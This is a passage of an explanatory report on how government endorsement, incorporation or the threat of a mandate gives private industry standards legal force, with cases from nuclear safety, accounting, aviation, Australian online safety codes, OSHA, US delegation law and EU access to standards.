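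Voluntary industry guidance on an earlier set of emergency measures shaped binding licence conditions within about a year of the NRC endorsing it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for large fires and explosions. The industry wrote guidance, which the NRC endorsed in 2006. Plants committed to measures based on it, and in 2007 the NRC added conditions to their licences requiring them to maintain those measures.

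With FLEX, the NRC made the duty binding from the start by modifying each plant's licence in a 2012 order. In 2019 it replaced the order with a general regulation but kept NEI 12-06 as guidance on how to comply. Plants are still legally required to keep their emergency strategies working. They can choose how to do so, but few have much reason to change their approach now that they have bought the equipment and trained their staff.

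The NRC treats some engineering codes more strictly by making them mandatory. Its regulations incorporate large parts of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for boilers and pressure vessels, which covers how to build and inspect the parts that hold a reactor's hot, pressurised water. A plant can still use another method if the NRC authorises it in advance, either because the method gives an acceptable level of quality and safety or because following the code would cause hardship without improving safety enough to justify it.

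In both cases, a plant that wants to depart from the standard has to convince the NRC. A plant that departs from the pressure-vessel code without permission has broken the law even if its method is safe. But departing from NEI 12-06 is not itself a violation, so the NRC has to find that the plant's strategies fail to meet the regulation. This puts the plant in a stronger position in a dispute, though how much that helps depends on whether it is willing to challenge the agency that licenses it.

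### Company accounts

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body founded in 1973, writes the accounting standards for American companies. Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the power to set accounting rules for listed companies itself. In December 1973, the SEC announced in Accounting Series Release 150 that it would treat the FASB's standards as authoritative and regard practices contrary to them as lacking authoritative support. It reaffirmed the arrangement in 2003.

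This recognition has force because listed companies have a separate duty to file financial statements with the SEC. An SEC regulation presumes that statements are misleading if they depart from generally accepted accounting principles, even if a footnote explains the departure. An outside auditor must also report on the statements, and the SEC normally won't accept them if the auditor objects to such a departure. A company without acceptable statements can't sell new shares to the public and may lose its stock-exchange listing.

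The standards are therefore mandatory in practice for a listed company. Auditors' professional rules allow a departure if unusual circumstances would make following the standard produce misleading accounts, but this is rare. Companies that dislike a standard usually publish an "adjusted" profit figure alongside the official one. The SEC allows this but requires them to show how the two figures differ.

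A dispute over oil exploration shows that FASB standards get their force from the SEC. Suppose a company drills ten wells at $10 million each and finds oil in two. Under the "successful efforts" method, it treats the $80 million spent on dry wells as an immediate expense. Under the "full cost" method, it records all $100 million as an asset and spreads the cost over later years, so it reports much higher early profits. In 1977 the FASB required successful efforts. Smaller exploration companies, many of which used full cost, objected strongly. In 1978 the SEC decided to accept either method, and early the next year the FASB suspended its requirement. Listed oil companies can still choose between the two.

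The FASB issued its standard in the usual way, in wording as mandatory as that of any other. The standard stopped binding companies in practice once the SEC was willing to accept accounts that didn't follow it.

### Courts, insurers and buyers

Courts also give weight to private standards when someone injured by a product sues its maker for negligence (failing to take reasonable care).

The classic American case on common industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed weather forecasts that would have led them to seek shelter. A federal appeals court held the tugs liable even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a new and available device, and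 that courts must decide what care requires.

Courts treat written standards in much the same way. Following the relevant standard helps a manufacturer's defence, but a jury can still find the manufacturer negligent, for instance because it knew of a danger the standard did not address. Ignoring the standard helps the injured person's case, though the manufacturer can reply that its own design was just as safe or that following the standard would not have prevented the accident.

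Making a standard compulsory changes only part of this. The comparison below shows the usual legal position in American states, though some laws bar certain lawsuits.

| | Voluntary standard | Standard required by law |
|---|---|---|
| The firm followed it | Evidence of reasonable care, but not proof | Evidence of reasonable care, but not proof |
| The firm departed from it | Evidence of carelessness, which the firm can rebut | Usually settles that the firm was careless, unless it has a recognised excuse |

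In every case the injured person must still prove that the carelessness caused the harm. The lawsuit also comes only after the injury, and only if that person can identify a firm worth suing.

Insurers and buyers can act earlier. Like the nuclear utilities' insurer, a property insurer can charge more for a building whose sprinklers don't meet a private fire standard. A large customer can require its suppliers to meet a standard, and a supplier that depends on the contract has little choice but to comply. The supplier still has a reason to spend as little as it can on passing the inspection.

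The American food company Kellogg required one of its suppliers, the Peanut Corporation of America, to undergo audits. The supplier paid the auditor, which rated its Georgia plant "superior" in 2007 and 2008. In the winter of 2008–09, salmonella in the supplier's products made more than 700 people ill and may have contributed to nine deaths. Kellogg's requirement had obliged the supplier to obtain a good rating, which it managed to do without running a clean plant.

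### Light-sport aircraft

The FAA had a similar problem when it relied on manufacturers' own declarations. In 2004 it created a category for light-sport aircraft, small planes for recreation and training. A normal aircraft needs a type certificate, which approves the design, and its maker usually needs a production certificate. A light-sport manufacturer needed neither and instead signed a statement of compliance declaring that the aircraft met standards that ASTM had written and the FAA had accepted. An inspector checked that each finished plane was in safe condition but relied on the manufacturer's statement that it met the standards.

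On paper this was a strong endorsement, because an aircraft needed a certificate to fly and the ordinary process was much more expensive than using the ASTM standards. The number of light-sport aircraft grew quickly, and the FAA decided to check how well the system was working.

Between September 2008 and March 2009, an FAA team visited 30 light-sport aircraft facilities, 14 belonging to manufacturers or their extensions and 16 to distributors. The *Light-Sport Aircraft Manufacturers Assessment* (FAA, 2010) reported that most could not fully demonstrate that they could comply with certain standards. Some manufacturers lacked basic quality control, and many had no system for correcting recurring faults. Distributors often assembled and inspected planes without using the manufacturer's procedures or records.

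Much of this looks like ignorance rather than fraud. The companies cooperated and gave the team unrestricted access. The team found that both the industry and the private inspectors who acted for the FAA knew too little about the standards and regulations. The standards also had few record-keeping requirements, so a plane's documents could be too poor for anyone to easily check whether it matched its design.

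Some signers had no means of keeping the promise in their statements to monitor the aircraft for safety problems and correct them. The Federal Register's *Issuance of Special Airworthiness Certificates for Light-Sport Category Aircraft* (2012) describes American companies that received foreign planes in pieces, assembled them and declared themselves the manufacturers, though they could not do what their statements promised. In other cases, a company sent aircraft from a country without the required safety agreement with the United States through a country that had one, where somebody else signed the statement.

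The assessment showed that the FAA had been issuing certificates based on statements that most of the facilities it visited could not fully support, but it does not prove that the planes were dangerous. In July 2009 the FAA's administrator, Randy Babbitt, said their accident rates were comparable to those of other private flying, FlightGlobal reported. In 2025 the FAA cited the category's "solid safety record" as a reason to expand it. Those are a regulator's judgements of its own programme, but they count against the idea that poor paperwork led to many crashes.

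The FAA concluded that it should reconsider relying on manufacturers' statements of compliance alone. Under its 2012 policy, if it found a statement inaccurate, it would refuse the aircraft a certificate until the manufacturer showed that the plane met the standards. The industry had meanwhile begun work on a standard for auditing compliance, according to AOPA's *LSA audit standards could address issues in FAA report*. That standard, F2839, appears in an FAA list of light-sport standards (2022).

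The FAA's 2025 rule expands the category but still lets manufacturers use a statement of compliance in place of type and production certificates (DLA Piper, 2025). Since 24 July 2026, staff who decide whether an aircraft meets the standards have needed training, and anyone who signs a statement has needed to be trained and certified, according to the FAA. This addresses the ignorance that the assessment found. It does less about a manufacturer that prefers not to check closely, because the staff who decide still work for the manufacturer.

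### What an endorsement needs

Private American companies that don't file accounts with the SEC can use the same FASB standards as listed ones, but no law obliges them to publish accounts that meet those standards. Some use them because a bank requires it, while many others keep simpler accounts based on their tax returns. An endorsement has little force unless a law or contract requires companies to meet the standard.

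The Wi-Fi speaker shows that the pressure to use a standard depends on how burdensome the alternative is. The Radio Equipment Directive also covers electrical safety and interference with other equipment, and for those requirements the manufacturer can assess its own product whether or not it uses a referenced standard. If it doesn't use one, it has to justify its design from scratch, but it doesn't need a notified body. The same presumption therefore puts far less pressure on the company's electrical engineers than on its security engineers.

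A regulator can make an endorsement more effective by making alternatives to the standard slow and uncertain, but it then loses the main benefit of endorsing a standard instead of mandating it, which is that a firm with a better method can use that method.

The third condition is that someone checks compliance. The FAA accepted private standards for both light-sport aircraft and airliner software, but it left light-sport manufacturers largely to themselves for the first four years. For airliner software, specially approved engineers review the work at several stages. These engineers usually work for the company whose software they review. Rushby acknowledges the conflict of interest but thinks they know the systems better than outsiders would, and that the FAA could not otherwise afford so much oversight. He reported in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software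 error. He credited this record partly to the industry's experience and its habit of investigating every accident, so the reviews can't fully explain it.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, are a serious blemish on the record since then. They killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what Boeing had specified, but the specification let it act on a single sensor's reading. Investigators later criticised how much of the safety review the FAA had left to Boeing's own employees. DO-178C is mainly a standard for making software match its requirements, so this software could have passed even a diligent check against it. When an endorsement makes a standard compulsory in practice, any gaps in the standard affect every firm.

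## Does the threat of a mandate change what industry agrees to?

Companies sometimes write a standard because they expect a government to impose one if they don't. Phone makers, for example, signed the common charger memorandum after pressure from the European Commission. A law can therefore affect what firms agree to even if it never passes. Economists have found that the threat of a law may push firms to accept a stricter standard than they would otherwise choose, but it may also lead them to adopt a mild standard early so that nobody bothers to press for a strict law.

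### Bargaining under a threat

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator negotiating with a polluting firm. If they fail to agree, a legislature may pass a law, so the firm compares the certain cost of an agreement with the cost of a law that may never pass.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that meeting a standard of strictness *x* costs the firm *x*². The threatened mandate has a strictness of 10, so it would cost 100. If the probability of the mandate is 0.25, refusing to agree has an expected cost of 25. The firm will therefore accept a voluntary standard up to *x* = 5, which also costs 25.

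The firm would prefer a weaker standard, and the regulator might settle for one. With no agreement, the average strictness would be 2.5, a quarter of 10. A regulator that cares only about this average gains from any agreement above 2.5, so both sides gain from anything between 2.5 and 5. Segerson and Miceli show that in their single-firm model, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. In the illustration, the strictness of the agreement depends on who bargains better.

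The strictest standard the firm will accept rises with the probability of the mandate. It also rises if the mandate would cost the firm more than a voluntary standard of the same strictness. For example, the law might require particular equipment when the firm knows a cheaper method, raising the cost of the mandate from 100 to 144.

| Probability of the mandate | Strictest standard accepted if the mandate costs 100 | Strictest standard accepted if the mandate costs 144 |
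|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.70 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 12 |

Doubling the probability of a law from 0.25 to 0.50 raises the strictest standard the firm would accept by only about 40%, because each step in strictness costs more than the last. With a rigid law and a probability of 0.70, the firm would accept a voluntary standard as strict as the law. If the law were certain, the firm would accept an even stricter standard in exchange for choosing its own methods. Segerson and Miceli similarly find that a sufficiently likely law can make the best outcome for society possible but does not guarantee it. If the best level in this example is 10, a probability of 0.70 makes it achievable, but a firm that bargains well might still agree to only 7.

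This assumes that an agreement removes the threat. Suppose instead that the firm expects the law to pass with a probability of 0.16 even if it agrees. The agreement then saves it an expected 9 instead of 25, so it will accept a standard of only about 3. A regulator therefore has to convince firms both that it will act if they don't agree and that it will hold back if they do. The CPSC, the American product-safety regulator, can promise fairly credibly to hold back because it has a duty to rely on adequate voluntary standards.

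Negotiating with a whole industry is harder than with a single firm. Segerson and Miceli find that free riding can make an agreement less likely, since a firm that stays out may still benefit if the others do enough to prevent the law. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some firms still have reason to take part when their industry faces an emissions tax unless it meets a joint target.

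The same example shows a possible reason. Ten firms each face an expected cost of 25 from the law, and the government will drop the law if their combined strictness reaches 28. Six firms can reach that target with a strictness of about 4.7 each, at a cost of about 22 per firm, less than the 25 they expect from the law. If one of them left, the other five would need 5.6 each, at a cost of about 31, and would prefer to face the law. Each of the six therefore has a reason to stay. The other four firms do nothing, because the six will meet the target without them.

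### Acting before the public does

In Segerson and Miceli's model, the firm responds to a threat that already exists. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models firms that can act early enough to stop the threat from developing. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise and campaign for a law. If they organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods.

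Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so firms only need to volunteer a standard strict enough that a campaign isn't worthwhile. Suppose the public values each unit of strictness at 10, and a campaign costing 40 would win a law of strictness 10. The public would gain 100 − 40 = 60. If the firms volunteer a standard of 6, the public gets 60 without campaigning. A campaign would then add only four units, worth 40, which is no more than it costs, so the public has no reason to campaign. Under the earlier cost formula, each firm pays 36 instead of 100.

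The firms won't volunteer anything if campaigning for a law is so expensive that nobody would start. Maxwell and colleagues find that the firms may also do nothing if campaigning is very cheap. People would then keep pressing until the voluntary standard was nearly as strict as the law they hoped to win, and the firms might do better to fight the law. For this reason Maxwell and colleagues question whether governments should pay for consumer groups to take part in politics. They also favour letting competitors coordinate their voluntary measures under antitrust law.

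Whether the public gains or loses depends on how the voluntary standard would affect a later campaign. It might give campaigners a higher starting point, so that they could win a law of 11 instead of 10. The firms would then have to volunteer 7 to prevent the campaign, leaving the public with 70 instead of 60. But if the voluntary standard made campaigners look unreasonable and they could win only 8, the firms could stop them by volunteering 4. The public would get 40 and would have been better off if the firms had done nothing.

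Maxwell and colleagues expect the public to gain if one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. Their conclusion also assumes that consumers can see how much firms have done and that firms cannot later renege, and both assumptions often fail. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme met neither condition in its early years, when members graded themselves. If a firm volunteers 6 to end a campaign and then quietly does 3, the public gets half of what it expected.

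The model also treats all consumers as identical, so everyone saves the cost of a campaign. In practice, someone who lives beside a chemical plant but would never have campaigned saves nothing, so a voluntary standard of 6 leaves them worse off than a law of 10.

Maxwell and colleagues tested their idea on American releases of 17 toxic chemicals that, by their account, no government was regulating at the time. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases, even after a statistical correction for the possibility that pollution drives people to join. This fits the theory that firms cut pollution to avoid a law. But people who join conservation groups may also buy different products, complain to local plants or work in them, so membership is only a rough measure of the threat of legislation. The government also began requiring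 companies to disclose their releases in 1987, which could have embarrassed them into cutting pollution without any threat of a new law.

Experiments give more direct evidence that a mild programme can weaken demand for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports that voters, activists and government officials were less inclined to seek much stricter regulation after learning about relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, so a company that stays out can weaken its competitors' attempt to head off regulation. The experiments measured what people wanted after hearing about a programme, not whether a legislature dropped a bill.

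Despite that risk, researchers usually think some threat is better than none. Segerson (2018) reviews the literature and notes that several scholars expect voluntary approaches to work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat.

### Public and private standards for the same hazards

If firms agree only to what they need to avoid a law, private standards should be weaker than government ones. To test this, Cheit (1990), in *Setting Safety Standards*, compared the standards that an American private body and a federal agency had each written for four hazards. He read their records, interviewed 72 people and watched one private committee revise its text. He counted a standard as reasonable if there was credible evidence that it did more than trivial good and that its costs were not far above its benefits.

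| Hazard | Private standard | Federal standard | Which asked for more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions in grain elevators | National Fire Protection Association: too lax | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA): reasonable | Federal |
| Fires from wood stoves | Underwriters Laboratories: reasonable | CPSC: too strict | Federal, on warning labels |
| Fires aboard aircraft | National Fire Protection Association: too strict | FAA: too strict | Private |
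| Unvented gas space heaters | American Gas Association Laboratories: reasonable | CPSC: reasonable | Federal, on an oxygen sensor |

Grain elevators fit the common view. The main danger is loose grain dust, but the private standard barely dealt with it and applied mostly to elevators built after its adoption. Cheit estimates that the standard affected at most a few per cent of elevators. OSHA's rule required existing elevators to control their dust too, though the agency took almost ten years to write it.

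Standards for aircraft fire extinguishers contradict the common view. The National Fire Protection Association asked airlines for more extinguishers than the FAA did, including more that used Halon, an expensive fire-suppressing gas. Its committee never explicitly discussed the cost, and some of the association's officials privately admitted to Cheit that they could not justify the standard economically.

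Cheit gives several reasons why a private body might set strict standards. Engineers dominate most of these bodies' committees, and many decide what good practice requires without adding up the cost. Insurers, firefighters, trade unions and companies that sell safety equipment also want strict standards. Even an airline may send someone from its safety department, who doesn't have to worry about the airline's profits. Testing laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories are even more independent, because their own engineers write the standards. Stores, insurers and building codes require the laboratory's label, so manufacturers often have to meet standards they dislike. But the laboratory can't be too strict, because it needs most manufacturers to keep supporting its label.

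The threat of regulation was a dominant influence in only one of the four cases, space heaters. While the CPSC considered a rule, the gas industry's committee made several substantial improvements to its own standard. But the agency most wanted a cheap sensor that shuts off the heater when oxygen runs low, and the committee refused to require one until the CPSC had made it compulsory. The threat had less effect on the wood stove standard, where Underwriters Laboratories changed only the warning labels. But the share of stoves certified to that standard rose sharply after the CPSC proposed its rule.

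The grain committee knew that OSHA was preparing a rule but still did little to prevent it. Cheit describes its members as resigned to regulation. In the earlier illustration, a firm gains nothing from an agreement if it expects the law to pass anyway. The wood stove makers might have drawn the same conclusion, because the CPSC issued its labelling rule even though the private standard had improved. Cheit thinks the agency never clearly recognised how much its proposal had already achieved.

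Four cases can show that private standards aren't always weaker, but not how often they are. Cheit chose private bodies with good reputations and left out trade associations, which he expected to be the least public-spirited. His more favourable findings are therefore weak evidence about a programme such as Responsible Care, which a trade association ran. A threat from the CPSC also can't explain most private safety standards, because Underwriters Laboratories had more than 500 published standards in the 1980s, while the CPSC had 21 in force.

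### Australia's online safety codes

Australian law makes the threat explicit. Under the Online Safety Act, which took effect in January 2022, the eSafety Commissioner must first ask industry to draft codes on illegal and age-restricted material. If a code gives the community appropriate safeguards, the Commissioner may register it, which makes it enforceable. If it doesn't, she can write a binding standard for that part of the industry.

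Companies therefore cannot avoid a mandate by agreeing to a code, as they could in Segerson and Miceli's model, but they can write the mandate's first draft. A code also applies to a whole section of the online industry, so a service can't stay out and leave the cost to its competitors.

The first codes dealt with the most harmful material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content. eSafety's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes* describes how they developed. In September 2021 the regulator published 11 policy positions to guide the drafting. In April 2022 it asked six trade associations to write codes for eight sections of the industry. They submitted drafts that November, and in February 2023 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told them the drafts were unlikely to meet the legal test. The associations revised all eight and resubmitted them at the end of March.

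Inman Grant accepted five codes, covering social media, internet access providers, equipment suppliers, app stores and hosting services. She refused two because they still lacked appropriate safeguards. According to Medianet (2023), one covered apps, websites and file storage such as Apple's iCloud, and the other covered instant messaging, online games and dating sites.

She delayed a decision on the eighth code, for search engines, because companies were adding generative AI to their search engines and she was concerned that the draft did not do enough to address this. The associations submitted a new version in August 2023 that covered the risk, and she approved it in September. The threat of a standard therefore helped her get a code for a new technology within about three months. With an ordinary mandate, she might have had to amend a rule already in force.

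Inman Grant herself wrote the standards that replaced the two refused codes. The regulator also ran the public consultation, which the trade associations had run for the codes. The dates below come from eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*.

| Services | Who wrote the rules | Registered | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, internet access, equipment, app stores and hosting | Industry | June 2023 | December 2023 |
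| Search engines | Industry | September 2023 | March 2024 |
| Messaging, games and dating; apps, websites and file storage | The Commissioner | June 2024 | December 2024 |

Services whose codes the Commissioner rejected therefore came under binding rules a year later than social media companies did. That delay weakens the threat of a mandate, because a company that expects her standard to demand no more than she is asking for in a code can refuse and save a year of compliance costs. There is no evidence in the record that the associations refused for this reason, and they may have disagreed with her about what was reasonable.

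The threat appears to have changed what industry agreed to in the five accepted codes, because the associations revised them after Inman Grant found earlier drafts inadequate. Her detailed comments would probably have led to some changes even if she had lacked the power to write a standard. Registering a code shows only what companies must do, not whether users now encounter less of the material.

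In July 2024 she asked for a second group of codes, on material unsuitable for children. HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025) says the codes mainly cover pornography, including deepfakes, and other harmful material such as content about self-harm. They require some services to check that users are at least 18 before showing them some of this material.

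The negotiations followed a similar course. After several extensions, the associations submitted drafts in February and March 2025. eSafety reported that in April Inman Grant told them none was good enough and gave them until 20 May to submit better ones. In June she decided to register three, covering hosting, internet access and search engines. Everingham reported in *eSafety Commissioner to register three adult content codes* that Inman Grant wanted further commitments before accepting the rest, which included the codes covering AI systems.

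She registered the remaining six in September 2025, and they came into force on 9 March 2026, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*. They included codes for the two sections of the industry whose drafts she had refused in 2023, and this time she did not have to write standards herself.

The associations may have taken the threat more seriously because she had carried it out before. But the second group of codes dealt with different material, so these services may have found its requirements easier to accept. The government was also introducing a minimum age for social media during the negotiations, and the associations had asked for extra time partly to consider it. Companies that already expected to check some users' ages would have had less reason to resist doing so under a code.

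## What legal problems arise when private standards gain official force?

Australia's eSafety Commissioner read each industry code before registering it, so a public official had approved every rule that companies had to follow. This control is harder to keep when a private body often revises its standard or enforces it. Giving a standard official force also raises questions about whether people can read it for free and what happens when the companies that write it use it against a competitor.

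### The workplace standards of 1971

Congress wanted OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator it created in 1970, to have rules quickly, so it let the agency adopt existing consensus standards without asking for public comment for the first two years. The standards OSHA adopted on 29 May 1971 came from the American National Standards Institute and the National Fire Protection Association, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (*29 C.F.R. Subpart A*).

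OSHA could adopt a private standard without public comment only if it kept the text that the private body had approved. In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a rule in which OSHA had changed a standard's "should" to "shall" without public comment.

OSHA also adopted particular editions. Under its *Incorporation by reference* rule, still in force in August 2026, a listed private standard has the same force as OSHA's other rules, although only the standard's mandatory provisions bind employers. To enforce a different edition, OSHA has to publish a document in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

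The private bodies kept revising their standards, and OSHA fell behind. It had based its rule on flammable liquids largely on the 1969 edition of the fire association's code, which the association revises about every three years. In November 2004 OSHA announced a project to update such rules, as ISHN's *OSHA publishes final rule on consensus standards* reported. One early result was a modest change in September 2005, when OSHA (2005) deleted five outdated references from its rules on sawmills, arc welding and a few other subjects.

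An employer who follows a newer edition of a standard than the one OSHA's rules cite may technically be breaking the law. OSHA inspectors normally overlook this if the newer edition protects workers at least as well. But even when the newer edition is stricter, OSHA generally can't penalise an employer for following the old one.

### Adopting future editions

Federal rules on incorporation by reference don't allow OSHA to keep up by requiring employers to follow whatever edition of a standard is current. Each approval covers one edition and excludes later changes.

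Suppose the fire association's committee voted to require a new ventilation system in every paint workshop. If the law automatically adopted each new edition of the standard, a workshop without the system would become illegal when the edition took effect, even though no official had examined the change or asked workshops what it would cost. A company that made ventilation systems would also have a strong reason to get its employees onto the committee.

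American state courts have often rejected laws that give private standards official force. In 1919 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down a law requiring electrical wiring to follow the National Electrical Code. The court said the legislature should copy out any rule it wanted and pass it like any other law. Courts have been more willing to accept a law that adopts an existing edition of a standard, because legislators could have read it.

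Congress found a compromise for cribs and other infant products. When ASTM, a private standards body, revises a standard that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has made compulsory, it notifies the commission. The new version becomes compulsory 180 days after that notice unless the commission decides within the first 90 that it doesn't improve safety. The commission can keep rules up to date without writing new regulations, and it can still refuse a bad revision. But it has only 90 days to find a problem, and a revision that nobody examined properly would still become law.

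Endorsement avoids most of the delay. The FDA can recognise a new edition of a medical device standard by publishing a notice, and can let manufacturers use the old edition for a transition period. It doesn't need a new regulation because both editions are voluntary. The FAA used an advisory circular in much the same way for aircraft software.

An agency can recognise a standard by notice only if the standard stays optional. In 2000 a federal appeals court threw out the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on monitoring industrial emissions because the agency was treating it as binding without having followed rulemaking procedure. An agency that recognises a standard by notice and then rejects every alternative could lose a similar case. The endorsements with the most practical force may therefore be the easiest to challenge, although a company that depends on its regulator's goodwill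 will hesitate to sue.

### How much power a private body can hold

A government can give too much power to the private groups that write a standard, even when the standard stays the same. In 1935 Congress let the producers of most of the country's coal, acting with miners' representatives, set binding hours and wages for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), partly because it let some companies regulate their competitors.

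Congress then passed a law under which private boards proposed minimum coal prices to a public commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority. American courts still allow a private body to propose rules to a government agency, as long as the agency makes the final decision.

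The Supreme Court applied the same idea in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The FCC makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. A private company estimates how much the fund will need each quarter, and the FCC uses the estimates to set the payments. An appeals court had found the scheme unconstitutional, partly because the FCC seemed to approve the private company's figures almost automatically. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, it found that the FCC had kept all decision-making authority and relied on the company only for non-binding advice.

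The decision makes it legally safer for an agency to rely heavily on private experts, provided it can overrule them. It probably also helps arrangements like the CPSC's, in which a revision takes effect if the agency does nothing. But the company in the case did not investigate or punish anyone, so the decision did not settle the law on private bodies that do.

### The horse-racing authority

That argument now centers on horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the racing authority's policy.

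The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found this unconstitutional in 2022. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC repeal, add to or change the racing authority's rules. The court accepts that the change fixed the rule-making, but still objects to how the authority enforces the rules. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) sets out the division of powers as follows.

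| Step | Who acts | What the FTC can do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a rule | The racing authority proposes it | Approve it, and change or repeal it later |
| Investigating, demanding records and searching property | The racing authority or its contractors | Nothing beforehand |
| Imposing a fine or ban | The racing authority or its contractors | Review the penalty afterwards |
| Suing to stop a violation | The racing authority | Nothing |

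In one of Duncan's examples, a vet had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. Private investigators searched the trailer, and the racing authority fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. The FTC declined to review the case. Duncan argues that such a review can't put the FTC in charge, because the search and the penalty have already happened by then and many people settle before any review. He compares this to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers and has the police review the fines.

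The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, upheld the same law in December 2025. Courthouse News reported that the court relied on the FTC's oversight. In its earlier ruling, the court had reasoned that the FTC could review penalties and write rules limiting how the racing authority enforces the law. The Sixth Circuit considers it enough that the FTC has these powers, but Duncan replies that the FTC would need to use them before the authority could be called subordinate.

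In May 2026 Oklahoma and other challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear their appeal from the Sixth Circuit. The docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) shows that the government and the racing authority had until 28 August to respond. The law was still in effect that summer, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*, although a court order barred the authority from enforcing it in Louisiana.

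Both appeals courts accept that a private body can write the first draft of a binding rule if a public agency can change it. The dispute matters more for a self-regulatory organisation that also investigates and fines its members, such as NERC, the electricity grid's standards body. NERC is probably in a stronger position than the racing authority because its regulator, FERC, can enforce the standards itself. However, unlike the FTC, FERC can't rewrite them.

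In the United States, an agency that only endorses a standard largely avoids the delegation problem, because the standard's private authors have no power over a firm that can meet its legal duties another way. An agency can also avoid the problem by incorporating one dated edition into its rules, since its own officials could read that text before adopting it.

### When an optional standard is part of EU law

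The EU's Court of Justice has been less willing to treat an endorsed standard as a private document. In its leading case, *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), Irish Asphalt had supplied crushed stone to go under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when it reacts with air and water, and the floors and walls cracked. The builder, James Elliott, spent about €1.55 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt.

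The contract required stone that met an Irish version of a European standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether that court had the power to interpret the European standard, which a private body had written and firms were free to ignore.

The Court of Justice decided that it did, because the standard was part of EU law. The European Commission had requested the standard, supervised its development and published a reference to it. Products that followed it gained a presumption of conformity. The Court gave these legal effects more weight than who had written the text or whether a manufacturer could choose another method.

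Treating the standard as part of EU law did not make it compulsory. The Court also held that the presumption did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the stone was good enough under a sales contract. A judge in a private lawsuit can therefore find a product defective even if it has full access to the EU market.

As a result, EU endorsement shares some of the legal problems of a mandate. Companies can ask national courts to refer disputes about a standard's meaning to the Court of Justice. The Commission also has more reason to examine a private text before referencing it. It began checking standards more closely after the ruling, and manufacturers complained that new references took longer to appear.

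### Who can read the standard

If a standard is part of the law, people have a strong claim to read it for free. But private standards bodies often pay for their work by selling copies, and a single standard can cost hundreds of dollars.

Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal documents online, has fought for public access to such standards in both the United States and Europe. In 2018 it and an Irish group called Right to Know asked the European Commission for four standards referenced in EU law, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal. Relying on *James Elliott*, it reasoned that the standards were part of EU law and that people needed to read them to know their rights and check whether a product complied. It therefore found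 an overriding public interest in releasing them.

The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect a referenced standard, and its ruling does not require the Commission to post every standard online. ISO and the IEC, two large international standards bodies, later went to court over the Commission's release of standards based on theirs.

EU law treats public access to a standard differently if the standard is compulsory. Cigarette makers have to measure tar and nicotine using ISO methods that the EU never published in its Official Journal. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation argued that the methods understate what smokers inhale, because smokers' fingers and lips cover tiny holes in the filter that the testing machine leaves open. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the unpublished standards could not bind the general public but could bind the cigarette companies, which could obtain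 them. A government that mandates a standard without publishing it may be unable to rely on it against the public.

The American dispute was about copyright. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit, posted hundreds of standards online that government agencies had incorporated into regulations, and ASTM and two other standards bodies sued. In September 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that posting incorporated standards without charge was fair use, an exception to copyright. The court found that the non-profit was informing the public about the law and that the standards bodies had not clearly shown that this reduced their sales. A lower court had refused the same protection for 32 standards whose text differed from the versions in the regulations.

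This means that when a regulation is out of date, a non-profit can post the old edition that agencies still enforce, but may have no right to post the current one that engineers use. The ruling also gives less support for posting a standard that an agency has only recognised, because recognition doesn't put the text into a regulation. In the United States, endorsement thus protects the standards body's income but leaves the public with a weaker claim to see what the regulator has approved. In the EU, an endorsed standard's legal effects were enough to secure access to it.

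### Companies that misuse a standard

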